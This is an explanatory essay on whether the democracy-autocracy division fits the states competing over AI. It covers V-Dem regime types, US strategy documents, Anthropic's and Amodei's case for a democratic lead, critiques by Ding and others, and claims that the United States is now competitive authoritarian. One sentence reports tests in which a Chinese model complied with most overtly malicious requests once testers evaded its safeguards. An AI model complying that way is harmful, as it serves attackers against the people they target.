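# Does the democracy-autocracy division still describe the states competing over AI?

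## What the democracy-autocracy division means and how AI strategy uses it

Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and world politics sort states into democracies and autocracies, with no category in between, and expect the two groups to build and govern AI differently. They usually count the United States, its European allies and Japan as democracies, and China and Russia as autocracies. The division appears in arguments about who may buy advanced chips, which governments should cooperate, and how fast companies should develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In many of these arguments, the underlying issue is compute, the advanced chips and data centers that companies need to train and run the models.

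Political scientists classify a state's political system, or regime type, by how its rulers gain power and what limits them. Long before AI, they disagreed about whether democracy is something a state either has or lacks, or a matter of degree. The disagreement now matters for AI because some of the states most important to the technology do not fit clearly as either democracies or autocracies.

### Democracy, autocracy and V-Dem's four types

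Most current measures of democracy build on the work of the American political scientist Robert Dahl. *On Democracy* (Dahl, 2015) lists six institutions a country needs to count as democratic. Citizens elect the officials who control policy. Elections are free, fair and frequent, with little coercion. People can criticize the government and the whole political order without risking severe punishment. They can get information from sources that neither the government nor any single political group controls. They can form independent parties and associations. Almost every adult who lives permanently in the country holds all these rights, including the right to run for office.

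Dahl added that every actual democracy has fallen short of the ideal, and his history of democracy shows that the standard has risen. When Alexis de Tocqueville visited the United States in the 1830s, he called it a democracy without hesitation, although only five of the six institutions were in place and women and most African Americans could not vote. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer therefore has to decide how far short of the ideal a country can fall and still count as a democracy.

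*Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) defines autocracy as a residual category, made up of all regimes whose rulers are not accountable to citizens by Dahl's standards. It includes Gulf monarchies, military juntas, one-party states and elected governments that rig the vote, which have little in common besides this lack of accountability. This is some reason to doubt that all autocracies will handle AI in the same way.

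Lührmann and colleagues split each side in two. Their scheme uses data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project with its institute in Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, apply it to the world at the end of 2025:

| Regime type | What rulers face | Number of states | An AI-relevant example |
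|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No real multiparty elections for the chief executive or the legislature | 35 | China |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections that are not free or fair | 57 | India |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair elections, with weaker constraints on the executive | 56 | United States |
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair elections, plus courts, a legislature and rights that constrain the executive | 31 | South Korea |

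The American entry is new. Until 2025 the United States had counted as a liberal democracy for more than fifty years.

Under this coding, a state counts as a democracy only if it scores above 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 for genuinely multiparty elections, above 2 on the same kind of scale for free and fair elections, and above 0.5 on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines 41 indicators of Dahl's institutions. A liberal democracy must also score above 0.8 on an index of constraints on the executive and do well on access to justice and transparent law enforcement. Within the electoral index, strength in one area can partly make up for weakness in another.

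Lührmann and colleagues concede that the 0.5 cut-off, like any on a continuous scale, is arbitrary. They cite a count of at least 14 ways scholars had drawn the line using ratings from Freedom House and at least 18 using ratings from Polity, two older datasets. Their own scheme disagrees with other datasets on 7 to 12 percent of cases (a case is one country in one year). Nord and colleagues mark 21 states as too close to the line to place with confidence, so the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95, with a best estimate of 87. They also mark the United States as possibly still belonging in the higher category.

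Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators go further in a commentary in the same volume as Nord and colleagues' work. They call the breakpoints arbitrary and warn that states in the same category may be quite dissimilar and states in different categories quite similar. If they are right, a state's label is an unreliable guide to its behavior.

The four types do not by themselves refute the two-way division, because they can still be grouped into democracies and autocracies, as Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data* shows. Defenders of the division can accept the whole table and argue that the line between those two groups matters most, while critics can argue from the same table that, for AI, the line between liberal democracies and everyone else matters more.

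### How the division entered AI strategy

An early and influential use of the division in AI strategy was the 2021 *Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US advisory body led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In its executive summary, the commissioners asked for far more AI spending to "safeguard the future of democracy". They also wanted American security agencies to show the world a democratic model of AI use, with privacy protections, audits, and redress for people affected by government AI systems.

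*A Favorable International Technology Order*, a chapter of the same NSCAI report, makes the foreign-policy half of the argument. It argues that the United States could not counter "authoritarian rivals" alone and proposes an Emerging Technology Coalition of like-minded states, perhaps as part of a larger democracy summit, to coordinate standards, research, export controls and investment screening.

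The commissioners thought democracies were vulnerable too. They listed democratic backsliding, in which officeholders weaken democratic institutions, among the dangers of digital tools, and warned that technology could "fuel extremism at home" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2021). They also applied the democracy-autocracy division less strictly in choosing partners than their language suggested. They wanted Washington to give formal research support to the Global Partnership on AI, whose members then included India, Mexico and Singapore, all of which V-Dem now classes as electoral autocracies.

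President Joe Biden made the division a theme of his whole foreign policy and tied it to technology from the start. At his first press conference, in March 2021, he spoke of a "fourth industrial revolution" and a battle between democracies and autocracies, as ThePrint reported in *In 1st presser, President Biden calls for democracies to push back*. He expected democracies to cope better with technical change because all of their people get to speak and to compete, according to the longer quotation in The Bulwark's *Biden*. That December he opened the first Summit for Democracy and called on leaders to "lock arms", according to OPB's *Biden sounds alarm at virtual summit about global democracy* (2021).

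The Biden administration's actions matched this language less well. Its sweeping chip controls of October 2022 targeted China rather than autocracies as a class. The second Summit for Democracy, in March 2023, opened with a panel that included Narendra Modi of India and Benjamin Netanyahu of Israel. *Biden Embraces Autocracies and Deteriorating Democracies to Challenge China* (2023), an opinion piece in Common Dreams, attacked that choice. Israel lost its V-Dem classification as a liberal democracy that same year.

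The second Trump administration kept the race with China but largely dropped the language of democracy and autocracy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, never uses the words "democracy" or "democratic". It opens with a "race to achieve global dominance", and its aim throughout is for the world to run on American technology. "Authoritarian" appears once, in an instruction to diplomats to counter authoritarian influence in international bodies. Elsewhere the plan refers to "adversaries", "rivals" and "countries of concern", which describe a state's relation to the United States rather than how it is governed.

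The terms for partners also don't depend on their form of government. The White House offered American chips, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", provided the deals meet security requirements that Washington approves. It set no condition about elections or courts, so a closed autocracy can qualify. It also proposed using secondary tariffs to pressure allies that sell adversaries what the United States refuses to sell, so a liberal democracy could face penalties.

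Some of the substance of democracy remains. The White House wanted AI systems that protect free speech, which is one of Dahl's six institutions, and it ordered tests of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. It also once supported "like-minded nations" cooperating on shared values. But the values it named were American, and it did not use them to sort other countries into two camps.

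Companies have adopted some of the language that the government dropped. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarizes it as a plan for a group of allied countries to scale up AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to key chips. Authoritarian states could then either move to liberal democracy in return for AI's economic benefits or face a superior military. This strategy relies almost entirely on the division between democracies and autocracies. In its comments to the Trump administration on the coming Action Plan, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, contrasted American AI built on "democratic principles" with "autocratic, authoritarian AI" from China, and mentioned China more than 30 times. The administration left the democratic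 half of that contrast out of its own document.

Going by the wording of these texts, two leading model developers now use the division more than the White House does, though the industry as a whole does not. The chipmaker Nvidia, which wants to sell abroad, has called export controls misguided and argued that America wins by sharing its technologies with the world. The journalist at Transformer thinks the companies' race talk serves their interests, since they have attached it to requests for data centers, looser copyright rules and lighter regulation. That may well be so, but a self-interested argument can still be correct, so the division needs testing on its merits.

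### Three jobs for one pair of words

People use the words "democracy" and "autocracy" to describe states, predict their conduct and justify policies, and arguments about AI often shift between these uses. As descriptions, the words distinguish Japan, where voters can remove their government, from China, where they cannot. The words are useful for prediction if knowing a state's regime type helps an observer guess how it will use AI on its own citizens, regulate its companies or choose its partners. The policies they can be used to justify include keeping chips from one group of states.

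The division can work well for one purpose and not for others. V-Dem classifies both India and Russia as electoral autocracies, which may accurately describe how their rulers hold power. Yet Washington gave Modi a place on the opening panel of a summit for democracies and treated Vladimir Putin as the opposing side. American officials were using "democracy" to justify a partnership with India, and that use no longer matched the description.

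Justifying a policy usually requires predicting how states will behave. The standard argument for denying chips to autocracies is that they would use AI for repression at home or coercion abroad, and that democracies would not, or would do so less. If that prediction is wrong, the policy needs a different justification, such as that an elected government arguably has a better claim to decide how a society uses a powerful technology, whatever it decides. But this argument depends heavily on the government actually being democratic, so it weakens whenever the government's elections or the limits on its power weaken.

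V-Dem's coders can partly answer whether the labels describe states well. It is less settled whether the labels predict anything about AI, but this can be tested in two ways.

### Testing whether regime type predicts conduct

A category passes the resemblance test if its member states handle AI more like each other than like states outside it. For example, a researcher could score four invented states on how freely their police may use facial recognition, from 0 (never) to 10 (without limit).

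| Invented state | Regime type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Liberal democracy | 2 |
| B | Electoral democracy | 7 |
| C | Electoral autocracy | 6 |
| D | Closed autocracy | 9 |

The two democracies average 4.5 and the two autocracies 7.5, but two states in the same category are, on average, less alike than two in different categories. The democracies differ from each other by 5 points and the autocracies by 3, an average of 4. The four pairs made up of a democracy and an autocracy differ by 4, 7, 1 and 2, an average of 3.5. Separating A from the other three states groups similar states much better, because B, C and D differ from one another by 2 points on average and from A by more than 5.

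Now suppose that B scores 3 instead of 7. The average gap within the two original categories falls to 2, the average gap across them rises to 5, and the two-way division passes the test easily. Changing one state's score can therefore change the result. Real comparisons have the same weakness, and it is severe at the frontier because the companies that build the most capable models are concentrated in the United States and China. With essentially one state on each side, the test cannot separate regime type from the other differences between the two, such as wealth, population, legal tradition and access to chips. The test is more informative about surveillance, regulation and the choice of partners, where many states have a record.

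V-Dem's experts count government censorship of the media when they rate a state's democracy, so a finding that autocracies censor more is partly built into the ratings. Policies the index doesn't measure, such as chip subsidies or safety rules, are a better test of whether democracies and autocracies behave differently.

The change test follows one state over time to see whether its handling of AI changes when it moves from one category to another. This controls for much that the resemblance test cannot, since a country keeps its size, its neighbors and most of its industry when its regime weakens. The test also helps distinguish between the rival schemes. The United States moved from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025, but the two-way division still counts it as a democracy. The four-type scheme therefore gives some reason to expect a change in American AI policy, while the two-way division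 gives none.

The change test can mislead in four ways. AI has developed so fast that policy would have shifted in every state anyway, so a state whose regime type changed should be compared with similar states whose regime type did not. Old laws and contracts can outlive the government that made them, which delays any effect. Causation can also run the other way, since a government that expands surveillance and pressures the press may be reclassified for doing so. Finally, a state that slips from 0.51 to 0.49 on the electoral index changes category although almost nothing has happened. Nord and colleagues guard against this last problem when they track episodes of regime change, counting only those in which the yearly shifts add up to more than 0.1 on that index.

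### Four positions

Defenders of the two-way division hold that the distinction between accountable and unaccountable rulers still matters more for AI than any other, as Anthropic argues in a paper looking ahead to 2028. Others reply that regime type is a matter of degree and that the leading AI states, including the United States, are now hybrid regimes, which combine democratic institutions with authoritarian practice. Theorists of techno-feudalism set governments aside and claim that the owners of digital platforms now rule through rent and dependence, as feudal lords did, and no longer through markets. Still others argue that states and AI companies are fusing, whatever the regime type, and share ownership, staff, functions or aims so closely that neither acts independently.

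## The case that the division still matters most

The fullest recent defense of the two-way division is Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026 on the contest between the United States and China. Anthropic starts from the idea that the political systems where companies build the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms for how everyone uses it, and it wants elected governments to have that influence. It singles out the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which rules the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories close to the frontier. The party already uses AI to censor speech, hack foreign companies and governments, and police ethnic minorities. In Xinjiang, a region in western China, security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications.

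Anthropic warns that powerful AI may remove an old limit on dictatorship. Rulers have always depended on human enforcers to watch and punish, which has restricted how far they could go. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that people who carry out a ruler's orders will often go only so far in cruelty, while machines would have no such scruple. He applies the point to soldiers in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), arguing that trained humans are more likely than an automated drone army to object to an unlawful order.

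### The aim of a 12 to 24 month lead

Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could be 12 to 24 months ahead in frontier capabilities by 2028, mainly because they control the supply of chips. It cites an analysis of company roadmaps projecting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories stay close by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centers, and training their own models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation. The company wants Washington to stop all three practices and promote American AI abroad.

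Anthropic uses two scenarios to explain what a lead over China is for. In one, Chinese laboratories take until 2029 or 2030 to match an American model from 2028, and democracies use that time to set norms and gain leverage over Beijing. In the other, Chinese models trail by a few months, the CCP deploys them faster across its economy and army, and cheap Chinese data centers give it influence over poorer countries. Anthropic also expects a close race to push companies on both sides into releasing models without proper safety tests.

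Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories are less careful, noting that only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. It also cites American government tests in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These gaps are large, but a comparison of two countries cannot show that regime type caused them.

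Anthropic's target lead would be hard to reach. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if its laboratories could not closely follow American ones. Even cutting them off completely would therefore reach only the lower end of Anthropic's range. A complete cutoff is unlikely because Chinese researchers also learn from published techniques and leaked ideas.

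Several defenders value a democratic lead in AI because it would allow more caution. Amodei calls the lead a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, similarly argues in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* for building a lead over China and then using it to put safety first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower gains in capability but still held that refusing to build the technology means either giving up its benefits or leaving it to authoritarian powers.

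### Democracies as the second threat

None of this implies that democratic governments will behave well. Amodei ranks the CCP first among the actors who might use AI to seize or entrench power, followed by democracies competitive in AI, non-democratic countries that host large data centers, and AI companies, including his own. This order doesn't match a simple division into good democracies and bad autocracies because Amodei weighs a state's capability along with its regime type. He therefore worries less about a monarchy with rented chips than about a democracy at the frontier of AI.

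Laws and norms normally stop a democratic government from turning its army and intelligence services on its own population. Amodei ranks democracies so high because, again, AI tools need few operators, so a government might get around those safeguards. He notes that some of them are already eroding in some democracies. He compares democracies to an immune system because people need them for defense against autocracies, but they can turn on the people they protect.

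Amodei's most concrete example is that the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. Until now nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. He therefore regards domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as illegitimate even for democracies, and would support new legislation or perhaps a constitutional amendment. By June he had also proposed a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, an "off switch" for such weapons that judges or a legal panel might hold, and a right for anyone facing government action to use AI as capable as the government's.

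Buchanan and Collins (2026), in *The Bitter Struggle*, put even more weight on the danger at home. Both worked in the White House, and Transformer lists Buchanan among the officials behind the 2022 chip controls. They argue that the United States and its democratic allies must not lose the contest over AI. But according to their publisher's summary, the deepest challenge is the conflict that AI will force within democracies, where each choice sets security against liberty and speed against caution. Buchanan also wants to keep AI from concentrating too much power in corporations and the state, according to GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?*.

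### The premises, and why correction matters most

These writers do not set their argument out step by step, but a reader can reconstruct it as four premises:

1. Democracies commit abuses, but elections, courts and a free press can expose and end them.
2. Citizens of an autocracy have no such means, so an abuse ends only when the ruler chooses to end it or the regime falls.
3. Advanced AI can make an abuse permanent wherever nobody is able to correct it.
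4. The states that lead in AI will largely settle how others use it.

On this view, democracies should lead. McFaul (2026), a political scientist at Stanford, gives some support to the claim about autocracies in *My Interview with The Wire China*. He has long doubted that bringing China into international institutions would democratize it, because transitions from communist rule have usually begun with a sudden break rather than gradual reform. If he is right, almost nothing could end the abuses of a regime that was able to prevent such a break, and AI might give a regime that ability.

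A small calculation shows that correcting abuses matters much more than good conduct. Suppose that each year a state free of serious abuse has a fixed chance *a* of starting one, and a state with such an abuse has a fixed chance *c* of ending it. In the long run abuses must end as often as they begin, so the share *s* of years under abuse satisfies (1 − *s*) × *a* = *s* × *c*, which gives *s* = *a* / (*a* + *c*). The numbers below are invented.

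| Invented state | Chance per year that an abuse begins | Chance per year that it ends | Long-run share of years under abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 10% | 25% | 29% |
| Weakened democracy | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Well-behaved autocracy | 5% | 1% | 83% |
| Any state whose abuses nobody can end | above 0 | 0 | 100% |

The democracy here starts abuses twice as often as the autocracy but spends about a third as much time under them. Evidence that a democracy has spied on its citizens therefore does not refute the argument, though evidence that it could not stop would count against it. If an abuse can never be ended once it starts, good conduct only delays a permanent one. With a 5 percent chance of an abuse starting each year, the chance that one has begun passes 90 percent within fifty years.

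The last row also applies to democracies. If AI allows an elected government to get around its courts, press and voters, the democracy in the example does worse than the well-behaved autocracy, because it starts more abuses and can no longer end them. So the argument rests mainly on a demanding version of the first premise, that democratic correction keeps working after governments acquire advanced AI. Amodei proposes off switches and equal access to AI to make that true, and in doing so he concedes that existing law does not guarantee it.

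### Whether AI would make repression permanent

The premise about permanence is the most speculative, and scholars of autocracy have challenged it on several grounds. Hegemon's *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, by a writer who made the case in *Foreign Affairs* with the security expert Bruce Schneier, accepts that AI could replace many officials. But people still have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler cannot judge their work. A dictator who replaced thousands of policemen with AI would depend on a few engineers, who could delay a warning or disable the cameras when it suits a rival. Governments that cannot build frontier systems depend on foreign suppliers. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle, for example, will operate the giant data center in Abu Dhabi that is central to the United Arab Emirates' AI plans.

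Some evidence suggests that officials also push back. A Chinese anti-corruption system called Zero Trust cross-referenced more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, points out that a regime that spots a dissident still needs someone to act, and that person can shirk or defect. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, also find inherent weaknesses in AI as a tool of repression. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), observes that the most digitally surveilled population in the world still protests, though surveillance may be suppressing some protest.

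This is good evidence about today's systems but weaker evidence about the ones Amodei has in mind, which could maintain themselves and command drones. It is a reason to replace "permanent" with "much harder to end". It does less to weaken the contrast between regimes. Engineers who can bring down a dictator are a kind of check, but they answer to whoever can pay or threaten them, and citizens benefit only if the engineers happen to side with them.

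### How a lead is supposed to spread democratic values

Supporters of an American lead in AI disagree about why it would benefit other countries. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) separates three accounts that officials tend to blur. Its author, Bill Drexel, is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, and shares the fear of Chinese dominance. Under "breakaway dominance", whoever gets far enough ahead gains so much power that its values spread by themselves, as British institutions spread with the steam engine. Under "encoded values", developers build norms into the tools, so a country has to decide which norms its AI should promote and then sell that AI widely. Under "emergent control regimes", rivals gradually work out shared rules, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons.

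Drexel thinks Washington relies far too much on breakaway dominance. Chinese laboratories trail by months, so neither side is likely to hold a decisive lead for long. America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and he credits diplomacy more than superiority for the victory over the Soviet Union. He also cites the internet as a warning. American engineers designed it on libertarian principles, but China turned it into a tool for censorship and surveillance, partly with the help of American companies.

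He is even more critical of American AI. Beijing requires AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", while the United States has no comparable vision of what democratic AI should do. Drexel thinks American developers may already be producing tools that weaken democracy more than they strengthen it, such as tools for deepfakes and microtargeted political manipulation. If so, an American lead might not spread democratic values, and the fourth premise would fail even if the other three held.

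Anthropic's paper draws on all three accounts. Its favorable scenario includes a lead that attracts allies, models that reflect democratic values, and talks with Beijing from a position of strength. Amodei's June essay adds a more definite mechanism, a coalition whose members share chips with each other and deny them to outsiders. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. The coalition would begin with democracies but could admit less aligned countries that meet its standards. This is probably the most defensible version of the plan, because it gives governments a reason to change what they do. But membership would depend on how a state uses AI, so the coalition could admit an autocracy that accepted the standards and should exclude a democracy that broke them.

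One critic doubts that repression at home makes a government dangerous to anyone else. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Amodei's argument strange because he concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the CCP's use of AI. Defenders of his argument can cite the hacking and surveillance exports that Anthropic describes, and Amodei's concern that a state that gets ahead may become impossible to catch because each generation of AI helps to build the next. These replies establish a danger from a powerful state with a record of aggression, but they do not show that every autocracy fits that description.

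### Whether a weakened democracy still differs in kind

V-Dem's reclassification of the United States in 2025 is a problem for anyone who wants Washington to lead the democratic side. The usual defense is that a damaged democracy and a one-party state remain different kinds of system. *The Weakness of the Strongmen* (2026) defines authoritarianism, at its most basic, as weak or near-absent institutional limits on the executive, and argues that democracies are deeply resilient despite their loss of confidence. On this view, the important difference is that opponents of the US government can still organize, sue it, publish against it and vote its party out of control of Congress, as they could in November 2026, while Chinese citizens have no equivalent means of opposing theirs.

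The invented numbers above partly support the defense. The weakened democracy ends abuses much more slowly than the healthy one, but it still spends far less time under them than the autocracy. The result depends mostly on whether the chance of correction is well above zero, and a state can lose a good deal of its liberal democracy before that chance gets close to zero.

But this defense moves the line. Opposition parties also exist in many electoral autocracies and sometimes win, so correction is possible there too. If the difference in kind is whether a government can lose power, then India belongs with the United States, and China with the other closed autocracies. Drexel already treats India as an indispensable like-minded partner. Dividing states this way may be sensible for choosing partners, but it is different from dividing them into democracies and autocracies.

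### Ding's charge of dogmatism

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates and analyzes Chinese writing on AI, criticized Anthropic's paper two weeks after it appeared. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he compares the company to a church and lists seven assumptions he thinks it takes on faith.

Ding begins with the deadline, joking that transformative AI is always two years away. Amodei predicted in January 2025 that it would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper puts its arrival by 2028. Recent progress has undercut the joke. Anthropic reported that Firefox, using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, and by September Amodei was saying that AI progress had sped up drastically since the summer.

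Ding's point about diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or army, is much stronger. Anthropic claims that a regime can field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding's research on more than ten general-purpose technologies found slow adoption every time. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would pull ahead by adopting AI faster, since its businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate. If AI takes ten years or more to change national power, it matters more that chip controls may push China to build its own supply of advanced chips. Ding allows that self-improving AI could break this pattern, and nobody yet knows how far it will.

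Ding's objection to the two scenarios bears most directly on the division. He thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world. He cites the scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who think this repeats, in reverse, the mistake of believing that the internet would spread democracy. He also denies that there are two separate national systems, noting that the American company Perplexity offers its subscribers Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. He adds that chip controls may undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants.

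Most of this counts against the claims about timing and about leaders setting norms. Ding shares the concern about AI and surveillance, and nothing in his critique implies that Chinese citizens can remove their rulers. A defender could therefore give up the 2028 deadline and the pair of scenarios and keep the argument from correction. This would weaken the policy case, because accountability alone gives some reason to prefer that democracies lead, but much less reason to treat the next two years as decisive or to accept every downside of a larger lead.

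### If the leading democracy does not stay one

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks why anyone should assume that it would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other advantage. A political version of the question is at least as serious, because even if every premise were true and the United States won, its government could then use what it had won to escape correction. Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today* presents American democracy as already under pressure and reports that Matthew Botvinick, an expert on both AI and democratic theory, warns in his book *AI and Political Freedom* that AI gives leaders with authoritarian aspirations a useful tool.

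One reply is that China's government is already beyond correction, while the American government might at worst become so, and a risk is better than a certainty. This is reasonable, but it assumes that an American government beyond correction would do no more damage than a Chinese one. An American government with a two-year lead in AI would have more power to do damage than a Chinese government level with its rivals, so the larger the lead, the more it matters that the leading country stays democratic.

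Another reply is that safeguards can come first, and Amodei intends his limits on surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons to do this. But the government would have to enact these limits on itself, and by his own account American policymakers have largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation.

The coalition offers a third answer, because it would divide power among many democracies, and some would survive if one failed. Power over chips is shared to some extent, since Anthropic credits the lead partly to companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Power over frontier AI would be less widely shared, because every leading laboratory in Anthropic's favorable scenario is in the United States. Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI can defend a country against powerful AI, and by that reasoning the allies could not resist an American government that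 turned on them. His coalition has standards for entry but no procedure for a member that stops meeting them, and the United States is the member whose failure would matter most.

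## The case that leading states are now hybrid regimes

Steven Levitsky of Harvard and Lucan Way of the University of Toronto, who study how elected governments turn authoritarian, think the United States has been competitive authoritarian since 2025. In this kind of hybrid regime, opponents really contest elections, but incumbents abuse the state to tilt them. They put India under Narendra Modi in the same category. China is outside it because it holds no contested national elections. If they are right, the contest over AI is between a hybrid regime and a closed autocracy, and the United States is courting another hybrid regime, India, as a partner.

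### What competitive authoritarianism means

Levitsky and Way introduced the concept of competitive authoritarianism in a 2002 *Journal of Democracy* article to describe countries such as Serbia, Kenya and Peru. According to NPR's *Is the U.S. slipping into 'Competitive Authoritarianism?'* (2026), they never imagined applying it to the United States.

They began with four minimum standards for a democracy, which closely follow Dahl's list: free and fair elections, voting rights for virtually all adults, broad protection of civil liberties, and elected officials who hold real power, free from control by generals or clerics.

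Every democracy breaks these standards sometimes. A regime drops below the minimum when its rulers break them so often and so seriously that the opposition no longer competes on roughly equal terms. The rulers typically spend public money on their own campaigns, keep opponents off the main broadcasters, and harass or arrest critics, but they seldom rely on massive fraud.

A hybrid regime differs from full authoritarianism because opponents can still fight the government in four arenas. They can win elections, and they can use the legislature to obstruct the government or at least denounce it. Courts that the government doesn't wholly control sometimes rule against it, and independent media can expose its abuses. Closing these arenas outright would do the rulers great harm, so they prefer bribes, tax audits and prosecutions that look legal.

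Competitive authoritarianism overlaps with V-Dem's electoral autocracy, but V-Dem's category is broader and includes Russia. Way calls Russian elections a facade in The New Republic's *Transcript* of an interview on October 29, 2026, so Russia is authoritarian without being competitive. Schedler's *Elections Without Democracy* (2002) used a similarly broad category, electoral authoritarianism, for rulers who want the legitimacy of elections without the risk of losing. The classifications also differ on the United States, which V-Dem's dataset for 2025 still codes as an electoral democracy, while Levitsky and Way place it below their minimum for democracy. V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, disagrees with his institute's coding and called the country an electoral autocracy in KIOS's *Concerns over autocracy in the U.S. continue to grow* (2026).

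"Illiberal democracy" is a milder label, which the journalist Fareed Zakaria popularized in 1997 for countries where democracy had spread but become separated from liberalism, according to Democracy Paradox's *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way* (2020). Under that label, a government that wins elections and then ignores constitutional limits is still a democracy, though a bad one. Levitsky and Way disagree, because a government that can prosecute its critics and deny them airtime has also made the next election unfair. Rulers have an obvious reason to prefer a label that still contains the word "democracy", and Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, used Zakaria's phrase for his own project in 2014, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump Has Taken Only Months to Accomplish the Level of Authoritarian Consolidation*.

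### The prediction and the evidence for it

In *The Path to American Authoritarianism*, published weeks into Donald Trump's second term, Levitsky and Way (2025) predicted that American democracy would probably break down before the term ended. They didn't expect a dictatorship, because judges, state governments and a professional army would still constrain Trump, and his party could lose in 2028. But they expected him to succeed where he had failed in his first term, because he now controlled the Republican Party and planned to staff the government with loyalists.

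A modern state decides whom to prosecute and audit, and which companies get contracts, licenses and tariff waivers. A president who makes these decisions politically can punish opponents without jailing them. An investigation takes up its target's money and time and damages their reputation even if it ends in acquittal, and a few prominent cases can frighten everyone else. Companies can also gain by cooperating. Levitsky and Way noted that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all leading AI companies, had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration, more than double their previous donations.

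A year later, Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt (2026), in *The Price of American Authoritarianism*, declared that the prediction had come true, and that the turn had been faster and gone further than the first year under Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey, Orbán or Modi. Their evidence covers several institutions:

- **Law enforcement.** The administration replaced career officials in the Justice Department and the FBI with loyalists. It then opened or threatened investigations of dozens of opponents, among them New York's attorney general, Letitia James, and the former FBI director James Comey. Trump also pardoned nearly everyone who took part in the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021.
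- **Opposition money.** Trump ordered investigations of ActBlue, the Democrats' fundraising platform, and of the Open Society Foundation, which funds civil society groups.
- **Media.** Trump sued *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times*, and the broadcasting regulator opened investigations into ABC, CBS, PBS, NPR and Comcast.
- **Universities and law firms.** The administration froze billions of dollars in research funding and threatened the government contracts of clients whose law firms had ties to the Democrats.
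- **The armed forces.** Trump sent the National Guard into cities, in some cases against the wishes of local and state governments, and told senior officers to prepare for a "war from within".

The three scholars admit that they did not foresee how routinely the administration would break the law outright. It canceled spending that Congress had approved and imposed tariffs by declaring emergencies that, in their view, did not exist.

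Their best evidence that opposition has become riskier is a comparison from *The Washington Post*. Large, top-tier law firms represented plaintiffs in about 75 percent of the lawsuits against Trump's executive orders in his first term, but only 15 percent in 2025. Other factors, such as a larger number of suits, may explain part of the drop, but its size fits well with the explanation that firms are afraid. The effect on the press is harder to judge because, as they concede, nobody can count the stories that editors decided not to run.

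In *Competitive Authoritarianism in America*, Levitsky and Way (2026) tried to make the judgment more systematic by applying eleven criteria that they had devised earlier to score 35 regimes. They found the American case comparable to Hungary under Orbán and far softer than Russia or Serbia in the 1990s. In an interview, Way called the United States a "very soft or mild form" of competitive authoritarianism. He said it qualifies because of national gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favor one party), frequent harassment of the media, attacks on civil liberties, modest packing of the media with allies, and skewed campaign finance.

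Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt call the American slide into authoritarianism modest and reversible because its opponents have hundreds of billionaires, more than 1,700 private universities and colleges, and a united opposition party to draw on. Hungary's opposition was divided when Orbán won easily in 2014 and 2018. Still, they do not expect the United States to return to stable democracy. They think the most optimistic scenario for the coming decade is probably a country that swings between dysfunctional democracy and unstable competitive authoritarianism, depending on which party holds national power, as Ukraine did in the 1990s and early 2000s.

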